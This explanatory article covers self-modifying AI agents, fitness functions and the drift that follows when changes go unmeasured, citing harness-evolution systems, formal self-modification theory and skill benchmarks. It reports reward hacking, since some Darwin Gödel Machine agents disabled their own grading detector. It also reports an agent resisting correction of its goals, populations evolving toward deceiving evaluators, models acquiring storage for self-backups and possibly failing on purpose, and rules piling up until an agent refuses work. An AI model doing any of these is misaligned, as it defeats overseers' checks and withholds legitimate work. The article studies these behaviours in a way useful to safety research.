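# Fitness functions for self-modifying AI agents, and drift without them

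## How an agent changes itself, and where a fitness function fits in

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions towards a goal, such as repairing a fault in a program or booking a journey. The model only produces text, while the surrounding software, called the harness, supplies the task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and ends the run. Since about 2022, researchers have built agents that rewrite parts of their own harness, or generate the data used to train their own model, so that the next run starts from a different agent. Such a lasting change is called a self-modification. It may make the agent better, worse or merely different, and finding out which requires measurement. A fitness function is an explicit measure of quality used to decide which version of the agent to keep.

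### What can change

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, acknowledge that the word "harness" has no settled boundary and define it broadly as prompts, tools, memory, verification rules, permissions and the code that ties them together. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes the harness by its function, which is to determine what information the model sees at each step, which tools it can call, what is kept when the conversation grows long, and when a task counts as finished. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, report that when the same model runs inside different commercial harnesses, its typical failures depend on the harness rather than the model family, and that the amount of text the model processes per solved task can differ by a factor of ten.

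An agent can therefore change its behaviour a good deal without changing the model. It can edit its prompts, which are its standing instructions. It can write to its memory, as in Reflexion, a 2023 agent design that stores written critiques of its failed attempts and consults them on the next try. It can add skills, which are stored files of instructions for a type of task, or tools, which are programs it can call. It can also rearrange its workflow, for instance by handing part of a job to a second copy of the model, or rewrite the harness code. Changing the model itself means changing its weights, the numbers set during training. In "self-rewarding" training, a model generates answers, ranks them itself and trains on the rankings.

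Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, sort the parts of an agent that can change into four components: the model's parameters, the text that conditions it, its tools and skills, and its architecture. They also point out that an engineer can delete a bad line from a prompt but can't remove a single bad update from a model's weights. An operator who kept an earlier copy of the weights can still restore that whole copy.

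### The loop and its formula

The cycle looks much the same whatever the agent changes: run tasks, collect feedback, propose a change, evaluate the candidate (the proposed new version), then adopt or reject it. Self-Harness is a convenient example because it describes every step.

The agent first works through a set of tasks that have automatic checks, leaving a trace of each message and command. The system then groups the failed runs by what the check rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general habit lay behind it. Two runs that ran out of time can land in different groups if one repeated a failing command and the other kept exploring without writing anything. Next, the same model reads these groups and proposes several small edits to its harness, each aimed at one pattern of failure. The evaluator scores each edited harness on both the "held-in" tasks that supplied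 the traces and a set of "held-out" tasks whose traces the model never sees.

An acceptance rule turns those scores into a decision. Let Δ_in and Δ_ho stand for the change in pass rate on the two sets. The system accepts an edit only if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

An edit passes if neither score falls and at least one rises. The system merges the edits that pass into the next harness, logs the others, and starts again. With the model MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the pass rate rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the first set and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the second. Both rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried. However, scores on the second set helped determine which edits were kept, so that set was not strictly held out, and 61.9% may somewhat overstate the final harness's performance.

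Researchers commonly write one turn of this cycle as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Here θ (theta) is everything about the current agent that can change. The trajectory τ (tau) is the record of what the agent observed and did. The feedback r may be a number, a pass or fail, or a written critique. The function f is the whole procedure that turns these three inputs into the next version, θ′. In Self-Harness, θ is the harness, τ is the traces, r is the verdicts of the checks, and f covers the grouping, proposing, testing and merging. In some systems θ includes part of f, so the agent can change part of the procedure it uses to rewrite itself.

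*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with different letters. It also defines a utility U, which scores how well an agent performs on a given task, and states the designer's aim as finding the update rule f that maximizes the sum of U over a series of tasks. The formula itself includes the feedback r but not U, and r may come from the outside world or from internal signals such as the agent's own confidence. The formula therefore produces a next version of the agent even when r has little to do with U, and it doesn't guarantee that this version is an improvement.

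### Fitness functions and proxies

The term "fitness function" comes from evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that score many candidate solutions and build the next generation from those that score well. The biological analogy is loose, because the environment eliminates the unfit in nature, while Lin and colleagues observe that a self-modifying agent may judge its own fitness.

Nearly every fitness function for agents is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. For example, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench stands in for general competence at command-line work. It is a reasonable proxy, but a harness could improve on those tasks and get worse at work the benchmark omits.

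Some definitions of self-evolving systems require a fitness signal. Lin and colleagues count a system as self-evolving only if some signal, explicit or implicit, steers its changes towards better performance. This excludes an agent that simply appends every interaction to its memory, even though each entry changes the agent's behaviour without being tested first.

### From proof to benchmark

The strictest known standard for accepting a self-modification is mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes this standard as part of a theoretical design. The machine starts with a program p, which contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its designer also gives it axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the reward the machine can expect to collect over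 the rest of its life.

The searcher tests pairs of possible rewrites and proofs until it finds a valid proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving p as it is. The rewrite takes effect only after that proof is found, and it may replace anything, including the proof searcher. Leaving p as it is includes the option of searching further and finding something better later, so the proof must also show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls such changes globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

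The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and limits on time and memory put many more out of reach. Agents built on language models face a more basic difficulty, because nobody has axioms for how a model will respond to a new tool. A proof also would not solve the problem of proxies. It would show that a rewrite raises the utility function as written, so if the designer had written the wrong function, the agent would provably improve at the wrong thing.

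*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with a test. The system began with one simple coding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, a second model read the log of a task the agent had failed and proposed one general improvement, written as a software issue. The agent then made that change to its own Python code, producing a new "child" agent. The model's weights never changed. The researchers scored the children on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real faults from public Python projects, and, in a separate experiment, on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

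The system does not keep only the best version. It has an archive, which admits every child that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent. The score comes in afterwards, when the system draws the next parent at random with unequal chances. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))).

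An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After four children its weight falls to 0.1, while a childless agent that scores 20% has a weight of about 0.05. So most parents are strong agents, but weak ones can still be chosen. This proved useful for the best SWE-bench agent, since two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents but later led to better versions.

Testing is expensive, so it is done in stages. On SWE-bench, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive continues to a total of 200 tasks. The 40% threshold is a rule of thumb based on the noise the researchers had seen in early runs. One full run still took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

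The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. The changes behind this included finer-grained file editing and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and selects the best. In the other experiment, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. This suggests that part of the gain was specific to the tasks used in the search.

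The comparison runs are more informative about selection than the headline figures. When the system always branched from the best agent so far, it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. When it had no archive and always continued from the latest version that still worked, it reached only 23.0%, and on Polyglot it ended at 14.0%, where it had started. This second setup is the closest these experiments come to self-modification without a fitness function, because the benchmark score had no influence on which version survived. It is not a clean test, though, because without an archive the system also could not return to an earlier branch.

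Evidence that the improvements were general is mixed. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, although the search did not use that benchmark. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only slightly higher than the starting agent when the model was replaced, with 33.3% against 32.0% for one substitute and 36.8% against 35.6% for another.

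The whole design depends on Zhang, Hu and colleagues' explicit assumption that an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks also gets better at modifying itself. The designers of a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, dispute that a single agent's score is a good predictor of what its descendants will achieve. The agents could not edit the code for the archive or for choosing parents, and Shah and Kathrotia recommend the same restriction for grading scripts and logs. The reason for this precaution is that some agents in a side experiment, described in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, got good scores by disabling the detector meant to grade them.

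### Drift, and change that only looks like it

Drift is a cumulative change in an agent's behaviour that nobody chose, though every step may have been deliberate. Suppose an agent adds a cautionary rule to its instructions to address each complaint it receives. After a hundred such rules, it declines work that it used to do well.

Confident drift is drift during which the agent's own reports or internal signals indicate improvement or certainty. The phrase is not an established technical term. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses a related term, "misevolution", for self-modification that leads to unforeseen or harmful outcomes, whatever the agent reports about itself.

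Engineers also use "drift" to describe changes in the data reaching a deployed system while the system itself stays the same. An agent that has not modified itself can start to fail because a website changes its layout, users begin to ask for different things, or a supplier updates a tool. An operator who sees only a falling success rate cannot tell this apart from drift in the agent.

A reference version, a frozen earlier copy of the agent, can help show whether a drop in performance comes from the agent's own edits or from a change in the world. Say an agent solved 70 of 100 tasks in January and its current version solves 55 of a comparable 100 in June. The operator runs the January copy on the June tasks. If the old copy also solves only about 55, the world has changed and the agent's edits are probably not the cause. If it still solves 70, the edits caused the drop. The underlying model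 and the grading must be the same for both versions, which is why Self-Harness fixed both before attributing any difference in results to the harness. The agent must also be unable to change the reference copy. Lin and colleagues warn that if a system can alter its own starting anchors, no one has a fixed point for detecting drift.

Most of what can go wrong involves r, the feedback in the update formula. An agent may keep changing itself while nobody measures the result. It may score itself, using its own confidence or its own review of its work. Or the measure may come from outside but be too noisy to show a real difference, leave out something people care about, or let the agent raise its score without doing the work.

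## Why unmeasured changes add up to drift

### An illustrative example

Suppose an agent proposes fifty edits to its own instructions. Their effects on its score on a fixed test follow a bell curve with an illustrative average of −0.5 points and standard deviation of 2. About 40% of the edits would then help and 60% would do harm.

If the agent adopts all fifty, the expected change is 50 × (−0.5) = −25 points. The total has a standard deviation of 2 × √50, or about 14 points, so only about one such agent in 25 would finish no worse than it started.

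Now suppose that an acceptance rule lets through only the edits that truly help. A rejected edit contributes nothing, so the average contribution of a proposal is

E[max(X, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = −0.5 × 0.401 + 2 × 0.387 ≈ 0.57.

X is the effect of one edit, and these effects have an average of μ = −0.5 and a standard deviation of σ = 2. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and φ gives the height of the curve at that value. Fifty proposals therefore gain about 29 points. The rule adopts about 20 edits, worth 1.4 points each on average, and rejects about 30 that would together have lost 54 points.

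The rule does more than reduce the number of edits the agent adopts. An agent that decided on each edit by coin toss would adopt only about half of them and still lose 12.5 points on average.

The calculation assumes that effects add up, but real edits can interact, as when two instructions contradict each other. It also assumes that the average edit stays equally harmful throughout. The gain of 29 points requires a test that measures each edit's true effect without error. The result depends most on the assumed average of −0.5. With an average of zero, fifty unselected edits would leave the expected score unchanged, but about half of agents would still get worse, many of them by 10 points or more. With an average of +0.5, an agent that adopted every edit would gain 25 points, and one that adopted only the helpful edits would gain about 54. Steady decline therefore requires proposals that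 are harmful on average, while accurate selection helps in all three cases.

### Judging a future self

The edits in this example are blind, but a capable agent might foresee which ones would harm it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would protect their own goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. If that always held, a rational agent would need no outside check to keep its goals from drifting. Hibbard formalized the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), proving that an optimal agent would never change its policy if it switches only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues then worked out when the argument fails in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

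In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and the policy it will follow from the next step on. A policy is a rule that turns the history so far into a choice. A utility function u rates each history between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less. The agent may replace u as well. How it values such a change depends on which of these definitions its designers have built in:

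Hedonistic: Q = E[u_next(h) + γV(h, current policy)]

Ignorant: Q = E[u_now(h) + γV(h, current policy)]

Realistic: Q = E[u_now(h) + γV(h, next policy)]

Q is the value of a choice, E is the expected value, h is the history after the world responds, and V is the value of everything after that. V repeats the same calculation for later steps. A hedonistic agent therefore rates each future moment with the utility function it will have by then, while ignorant and realistic agents use their present one throughout. Only the realistic agent takes into account that a new policy will act differently.

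Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that submits its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface allows a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Issuing the command is optimal for a hedonistic agent because it would then receive a perfect rating at every future step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), and no way of playing chess can score higher.

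A realistic agent leaves the command alone. It judges the future by its current utility function, which rewards winning, and it predicts that a successor satisfied with any position would play badly. An ignorant agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts the future as if modifying itself won't change its policy. It therefore rates every self-modification as equally good and may damage itself by accident.

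Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose equally good actions, as rated by the original utility function. The proof moves forward one step at a time. If a possible successor would act worse in some situation that could arise next, the agent gives that situation some probability and correctly predicts what the successor would do in it. Adopting the successor therefore has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. Unlike Hibbard's result, this one holds even if the agent changes itself when two options are tied.

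Judging an edit by the agent's present utility function protects the goal because the edit can't change the standard used to judge it. If the edit can change that standard, the easiest way to get a high rating is to lower the standard. Agents built on language models don't calculate any of these functions, but their designers face a similar choice. An agent that rewrites its own grading instructions, then grades the rewrite by the new instructions, is much like the hedonistic chess player. Grading by the old instructions avoids that problem, although someone still has to find out what the edit does.

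The guarantee also has unwelcome consequences. A realistic agent protects its initial utility function even if the function contains a mistake, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they meant it to keep learning what to value, it may have reason to modify itself to stop learning. It might also tamper with the chess program so that it reports false wins, since this changes the utility function's input but not the function itself.

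### Small errors of choice can compound

The guarantee also depends on an agent that always takes the best action and has an accurate picture of its environment. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but allowed the agent to be slightly imperfect. Their "ε-optimizer" makes a choice at the outset that is worth at most ε (epsilon) less than the best possible choice, counting all discounted future utility. They compare the policy in force at step t with what the initial policy would achieve from the same point on. In the worst case, the expected loss is

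min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is a ceiling, because an agent can collect at most 1/(1 − γ) utility from any point onwards. The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ (delta) at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. The agent's error at step 1 can't exceed ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which increases with t.

If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the ceiling is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and it reaches the ceiling by step 67. From then on, the agent may achieve nothing. Discounted to step 1, a loss of 10 at step 67 is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted error of 0.01. The possible loss grows more slowly for a more patient agent. With γ = 0.99, the ceiling is 100, and the loss takes until step 918 to reach it.

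Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong picture of the environment, or too strong a preference for early rewards. These agents can lose value, but the limit on the loss doesn't grow with time. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at every step and γ is 0.9, the loss stays within 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. The loss is limited because such an agent never adopts a successor that it rates as worse, and its ratings are nearly right. An agent that chooses imperfectly may adopt a successor that it rates as worse, and that successor then makes the next choice.

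This is a worst-case result. No better guarantee is possible under these assumptions, but Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any step, and that nobody outside can correct it. Someone who truly cared less about the distant future would have little to worry about, since the loss as valued at step 1 never exceeds ε. The result matters if designers added discounting only to make planning manageable and still care how the agent performs later.

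A related result is a reason to keep old versions. If the initial policy is still within ε of the best in the situation the agent has reached, restoring it loses at most ε and may recover far more. An operator can use this result only by keeping a copy of that policy and noticing that the current one has become worse.

### Why a lineage need not improve

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population of AI systems that design their own successors, whereas Everitt et al. and Tětek et al. follow one agent through time. "Fitness" here means reproductive success, as in biology. People do not control the probabilities with which each program produces descendants, but they do decide how much computing power those descendants receive. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, since a redesigned system may have little in common with its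 parent and will almost never return to an earlier design.

Harris gives a simple example showing that fitness doesn't always rise in such a population. If every program designs exactly one successor, the tree is a single line, and the fitness of successive programs can follow any sequence, including one that falls to zero. People control the resources, but they can't choose between programs because each generation has only one.

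The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory from which Harris starts, separates the two forces at work:

change in average quality = covariance of relative fitness and quality + average change from parent to offspring.

The covariance term represents selection and is positive when better versions leave more descendants. The last term is the effect of redesign alone. The equation describes populations, but it also applies loosely to the fifty edits. Redesign contributes −0.5 points per edit, and an agent that adopts every edit has no selection to offset this loss. Rejecting the harmful edits adds about 1.07 points per proposal, which turns the loss into a gain of 0.57.

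Harris then proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and each program has at least some fixed probability η (eta) of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on reproduces only itself. The locked copies preserve whatever level the population has reached, even if all the new designs are worse. A weaker condition, that each program has probability η of producing offspring at least as fit as itself, is not enough, because average fitness can then oscillate forever. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive works similarly to the locked copies, since it lets the search return to earlier agents.

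The model leaves out communication between programs, and its programs cannot adapt their designs to what rivals or people do. Whether high fitness is desirable also depends on what raises it. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, a population that satisfies his conditions will evolve towards both greater capability and greater deception. He suggests replacing human judgement with automated tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but not the reward for exploiting the tests.

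These results show that such decline can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in real agents. *Devil's Moltbook* argues, under its own formal assumptions, that a system cannot combine continuous self-modification, complete isolation and unchanging safety. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats this as a design constraint rather than an empirical law. It also calls the frequency of drift without an attacker an open question, partly because most of the evidence begins after a change has entered the agent's memory or skills. Such evidence seldom shows which other candidates were available or what signal was used to rank them.

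### Selection without an explicit measure

Living things evolved without anyone scoring them, which suggests that self-modifying agents might not need a fitness function either. *Genesis* (2026), which introduces a software platform for studying this kind of evolution, starts from the same observation. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) reports a direct trial with simulated organisms. The experimenters began with a score based on how fast each organism acquired energy, then reduced the score's weight to zero over 2,000 generations. After that, selection came only from the physical constraints of the simulated world.

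Seven of the twelve runs, each 10,000 generations long, kept up some evolutionary activity. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that stay active extends from 30% to 83%. Neutral drift was one of three ways the other runs failed. The result shows that evolution can continue without a score, but continued activity is little evidence of usefulness, and these organisms had no assigned task.

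Researchers who study open-ended evolution call a bare survival threshold a minimal criterion. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains that an individual is either viable or not, and the viable ones are not ranked. The paper also notes that unselected change seems to be part of how biological complexity arises, so some drift may help a search that is meant to explore. But a bare threshold is a weak safeguard for an agent with a job to do, because the agent in the opening example could lose its 25 points and still pass if it started far enough above the threshold.

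*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. The researchers placed copies of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, in a network of simulated Linux computers. The model explored its surroundings, listed strategies for acquiring storage space, and wrote code to carry them out. The researchers kept the records of a run only if it had gained usable space. After collecting about 4,500 records, they trained the original model on what they had kept and repeated the process with the newly trained model. Storage stood for survival because it could hold backups of the agent or its data.

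Dodgson and colleagues followed three lineages, named Terese, Miri and Katalin, through thirteen versions each. They trained Terese on all its earlier data, and in separate tests the share of available space it freed rose from 3.1% to 16.6%. More than half of that gain came from the first round of training. Miri, which from its sixth version learned only from its three most recent rounds, rose from 3.4% to 9.0%. Katalin's later versions learned from its three best-scoring earlier rounds. In the main run, its share rose from 4.5% to 13.9% by the eleventh version, then fell back to 4.5% by the thirteenth. The researchers blame the emphasis on peak performance over continuity, but with one lineage per method, chance is hard to rule out.

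Dodgson and colleagues describe this as learning without a reward, an objective function or an externally defined fitness criterion. But in the terms used here, their system does have a fitness function, which measures the change in storage and accepts any run where that change is above zero. The model's standing instructions also included the goal of finding and freeing up space for future backups. Survival did not literally determine which agents continued either, since the researchers trained another version of Katalin after its performance had dropped by more than half.

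Storage is hard to fake, which is an advantage over letting a model grade its own work, but it is a poor measure of what people want from a coding agent. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the original model solved 77.6% on the first attempt, and the final versions of the three lineages solved between 74% and 76%. The storage measure also didn't account for damage. A simulated network could end up so broken that the researchers had to replace it, and they included challenges to see how soon the model unlearned its refusal to write potentially destructive code.

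In Terese's third version, 55% of the code written in the main run worked at the first attempt. From the sixth version on, none did, though most of it still ran in the end. Nobody had selected directly for this change. Dodgson and colleagues think the models had learned to fail on purpose, because the error messages gave them information and extra attempts. A simpler explanation may be that the models learned to imitate failed first attempts, because the filter kept every step of a successful run, including the failures.

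Novelty search is a different way of doing without a goal. It rewards an individual for behaving unlike those that came before, usually measured by the average distance to the k most similar behaviours, with k chosen by the designer. A simulated robot in a maze scores well by reaching places that no earlier robot reached. This can work better than searching directly for the exit if the direct route leads into a dead end. According to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), novelty search gives consistently better results on deceptive problems of this sort.

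*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* itself points out, though, that novelty search replaces one objective, task performance, with another, and *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) likewise finds an externally imposed evaluation function at its core. The designer still has to decide which differences in behaviour count. For example, two robots may follow different paths to the same spot, and a measure based only on where they end up would treat them as identical. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this choice the most challenging part of the method.

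Novel behavior also isn't necessarily useful. In a small maze, a search that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. But an agent that can edit its own code has far more ways to behave, and nearly all the unfamiliar ones are useless or harmful. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains of this kind, and proposes combining it with people who choose the results they find promising.

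## What tests show about the changes agents write for themselves

The example of the fifty edits assumed an average effect of −0.5 points per edit, but researchers can measure the effect of changes that agents write. They let a model write a skill or a set of standing instructions, then compare an agent's results with and without the new text. The average effect was positive in some experiments and negative in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model had seen scored attempts at the work before it wrote.

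### Skills written before the work begins

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the changes agents write for themselves. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields. The tasks include finding flood-prone sites in river data and analysing hedge funds' regulatory filings. Each task runs in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system. A test script, rather than a model, then checks the agent's output and records a pass only if every check succeeds.

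The benchmark tests agents under three conditions: with no skills, with curated skills that contributors supplied and reviewers vetted, and with only self-generated skills, which an agent wrote for the task beforehand. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

Li and colleagues tested self-generated skills on three of these combinations, using two sessions per task. In the first, an agent read the task and could inspect its files, but was told not to solve it. It used Anthropic's guide to writing skills to write one or more skills for that type of task. In the second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with those skills but none of the first agent's reasoning.

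| Agent and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. A few runs are missing from the self-generated results, but they can't account for the drop. Gemini had the most missing runs, and even if all of them had passed, its pass rate would still have fallen by about 8 points.

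An earlier version of the benchmark, from February 2026, gave a much milder result. Self-generated skills changed the pass rate by an average of −1.3 points across five combinations, ranging from −5.6 for GPT-5.2 to +1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer version used a different procedure, different models and a revised set of tasks, so the gap doesn't show that newer models write worse skills. In the earlier procedure, the agent wrote down what it thought it needed to know and then attempted the task itself. In the newer one, a later session has to rely on the stored text, which is closer to real self-modification.

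The separation created new kinds of failure, some of which had little to do with how well the skills were written. Li and colleagues audited a small number of runs, chosen mostly because results differed widely between conditions. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills. With Claude Code, both sessions shared one container, and writing the skills sometimes took up the whole run. In one task, the first agent produced a correct 3D file but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions told it not to solve the task. The run ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

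Skills that agents did use could turn a guess into a rule. One task asked for the mass of a scanned object, and the generated skill stated as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres. Its script converted the units by a factor of 1,000. Agents in two later runs used the script without questioning it, and both got a mass wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill warned against this assumption, but the benchmark's maintainers changed the check ten days later to also accept the millimetre reading, so the assumption may have been less unreasonable than the score suggested.

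The clearest success in the audit, a generated skill for repairing a web page, was also suspect. It passed every time, while the curated skill always failed. But the first agent had written it inside the same container that the test script would later check, and the skill listed the page's faulty components and every identifier the script looked for. It contained the answers to that one task and would have been of little use on another web page.

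Unlike the generated skills, the curated skills had been tested for usefulness, so the gap of 26 to 36 points between them can't be attributed only to whether a human or a machine wrote them. Reviewers accepted only 87 of 400 submitted tasks. Before accepting one, they ran agents with and without the curated skills, and they rejected tasks that agents could solve without them. Even after this vetting, curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked.

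### Standing instructions for a codebase

Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, at the start of every session. These context files describe a project's layout, tools and conventions. Several agents have a built-in command that writes one, and the file then affects every later session.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model on two sets of Python tasks. The first set had 300 SWE-bench tasks from popular projects without context files. The second was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file that its own model had written. On the second set, it also attempted each task once with the developers' file.

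The model-written files lowered the success rate in five of the eight settings, which alone is weak evidence of harm, since eight coin tosses give five or more heads about 36% of the time. The success rate fell by an average of 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, with p-values of 0.87 and 0.37. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect, so these falls could easily be chance. The increase in cost was much clearer, at 20% on the first set and 23% on the second.

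The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. Most of the model-written files included an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, took longer because it spent steps finding and rereading a context file it had already received.

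The developers' files did better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), although their average gain of 2.4 points over no file at all could be chance. A likely reason is that a developer can record something the code doesn't reveal, while a model that has only read the code mostly repeats what the code already shows. Having a stronger model write the files didn't reliably help. When two smaller models received files written by GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of their own, their results improved by 2% on the first set of tasks and worsened by 3% on the second.

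A smaller experiment from July 2026 also found no clear effect on success. Khatri (*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, 2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, for 288 scored runs in total. The agents worked with no context, with the project's existing AGENTS.md in their instructions, or with reference pages they could consult. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without context and 55.6% with either the file or the reference pages. Codex passed 58.8% without context, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the reference pages.

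This is only indirect evidence about self-written changes, because Khatri chose existing AGENTS.md files for their quality. Software had generated the reference pages for two of the projects. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that it would have detected a true 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

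One result suggests that an instruction can help by giving the agent a fact it would otherwise have to learn by waiting. The file for one project warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without any context and 2.44 times with the file, and its average working time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The result covers only a handful of tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the fact.

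### Skills drawn from scored attempts

The results are better when a model writes from a record of what worked and what failed. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), Huang, Xu and colleagues tested six models on five kinds of task, including spreadsheets, software repair and web search. They split the tasks of each kind in half. A model attempted the first half, and an "extractor" model, sometimes the same one, read each attempt along with its outcome. The extractor listed what had helped and what had gone wrong, merged the lists and wrote a single skill. The first model then attempted the other half with that skill in its instructions.

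The second half had played no part in writing the skill, so the skill couldn't succeed by storing answers. Skills improved results in 75% of the 150 combinations of extractor, model and type of task, and made them worse in 25%. For software repair, 13% of the skills made results worse, compared with 47% for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

The closest match to self-modification is the 25 combinations in which a model wrote the skill from its own attempts. Results improved in 19 of these, got worse in five and stayed the same in one, for an average gain of about 2.4 points. If an acceptance rule had rejected only the five harmful skills, the average gain would have been about 3.0. On this evidence, an agent that adopted every such skill would gain on average, unlike the agent in the fifty-edit example, but it would sometimes adopt a skill that lowered its results by up to 4.3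 points. Each combination was run only three times, so some of the smaller gains and losses may be noise.

Scored attempts helped most when some of them had succeeded. When Huang and colleagues varied the share of successful attempts that the extractor saw, skills based only on failures did worst. An agent can learn what to avoid from failed attempts, but they may not include a method that works.

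*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds tests and revision. Its agent, MUSE, writes a skill from an earlier run and checks it before storing it. If the skill includes code and tests, the code must pass them. Otherwise, the system relies on weaker evidence, such as whether the skill runs without errors. When a check fails, the agent reads the error and revises the skill. MUSE also stores notes about how each skill has performed in use alongside the skill itself.

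The experiment used 75 tasks from SkillsBench, with GPT-5.5 as the model. MUSE scored 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with skills it had written itself and 59.67% with the benchmark's human-written skills. The same procedure gave smaller gains for two other agents using the same model. Codex's score rose from 44.80% to 47.52%, and Claude Code's from 42.43% to 44.27%.

MUSE had no usable skill of its own for 28 of the 75 tasks and received a score of zero on them. The reported averages imply that it had also scored zero on those tasks without skills. On the other 47 tasks, its own skills raised its score from 74.9% to 85.2%, compared with 81.2% with human-written ones. The averages also imply that human-written skills brought it to about 24% on the 28 tasks where its own attempts hadn't produced a usable skill. Self-written skills therefore made MUSE more reliable at tasks it could already do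 at least some of the time, while human-written skills also helped with tasks it had never managed.

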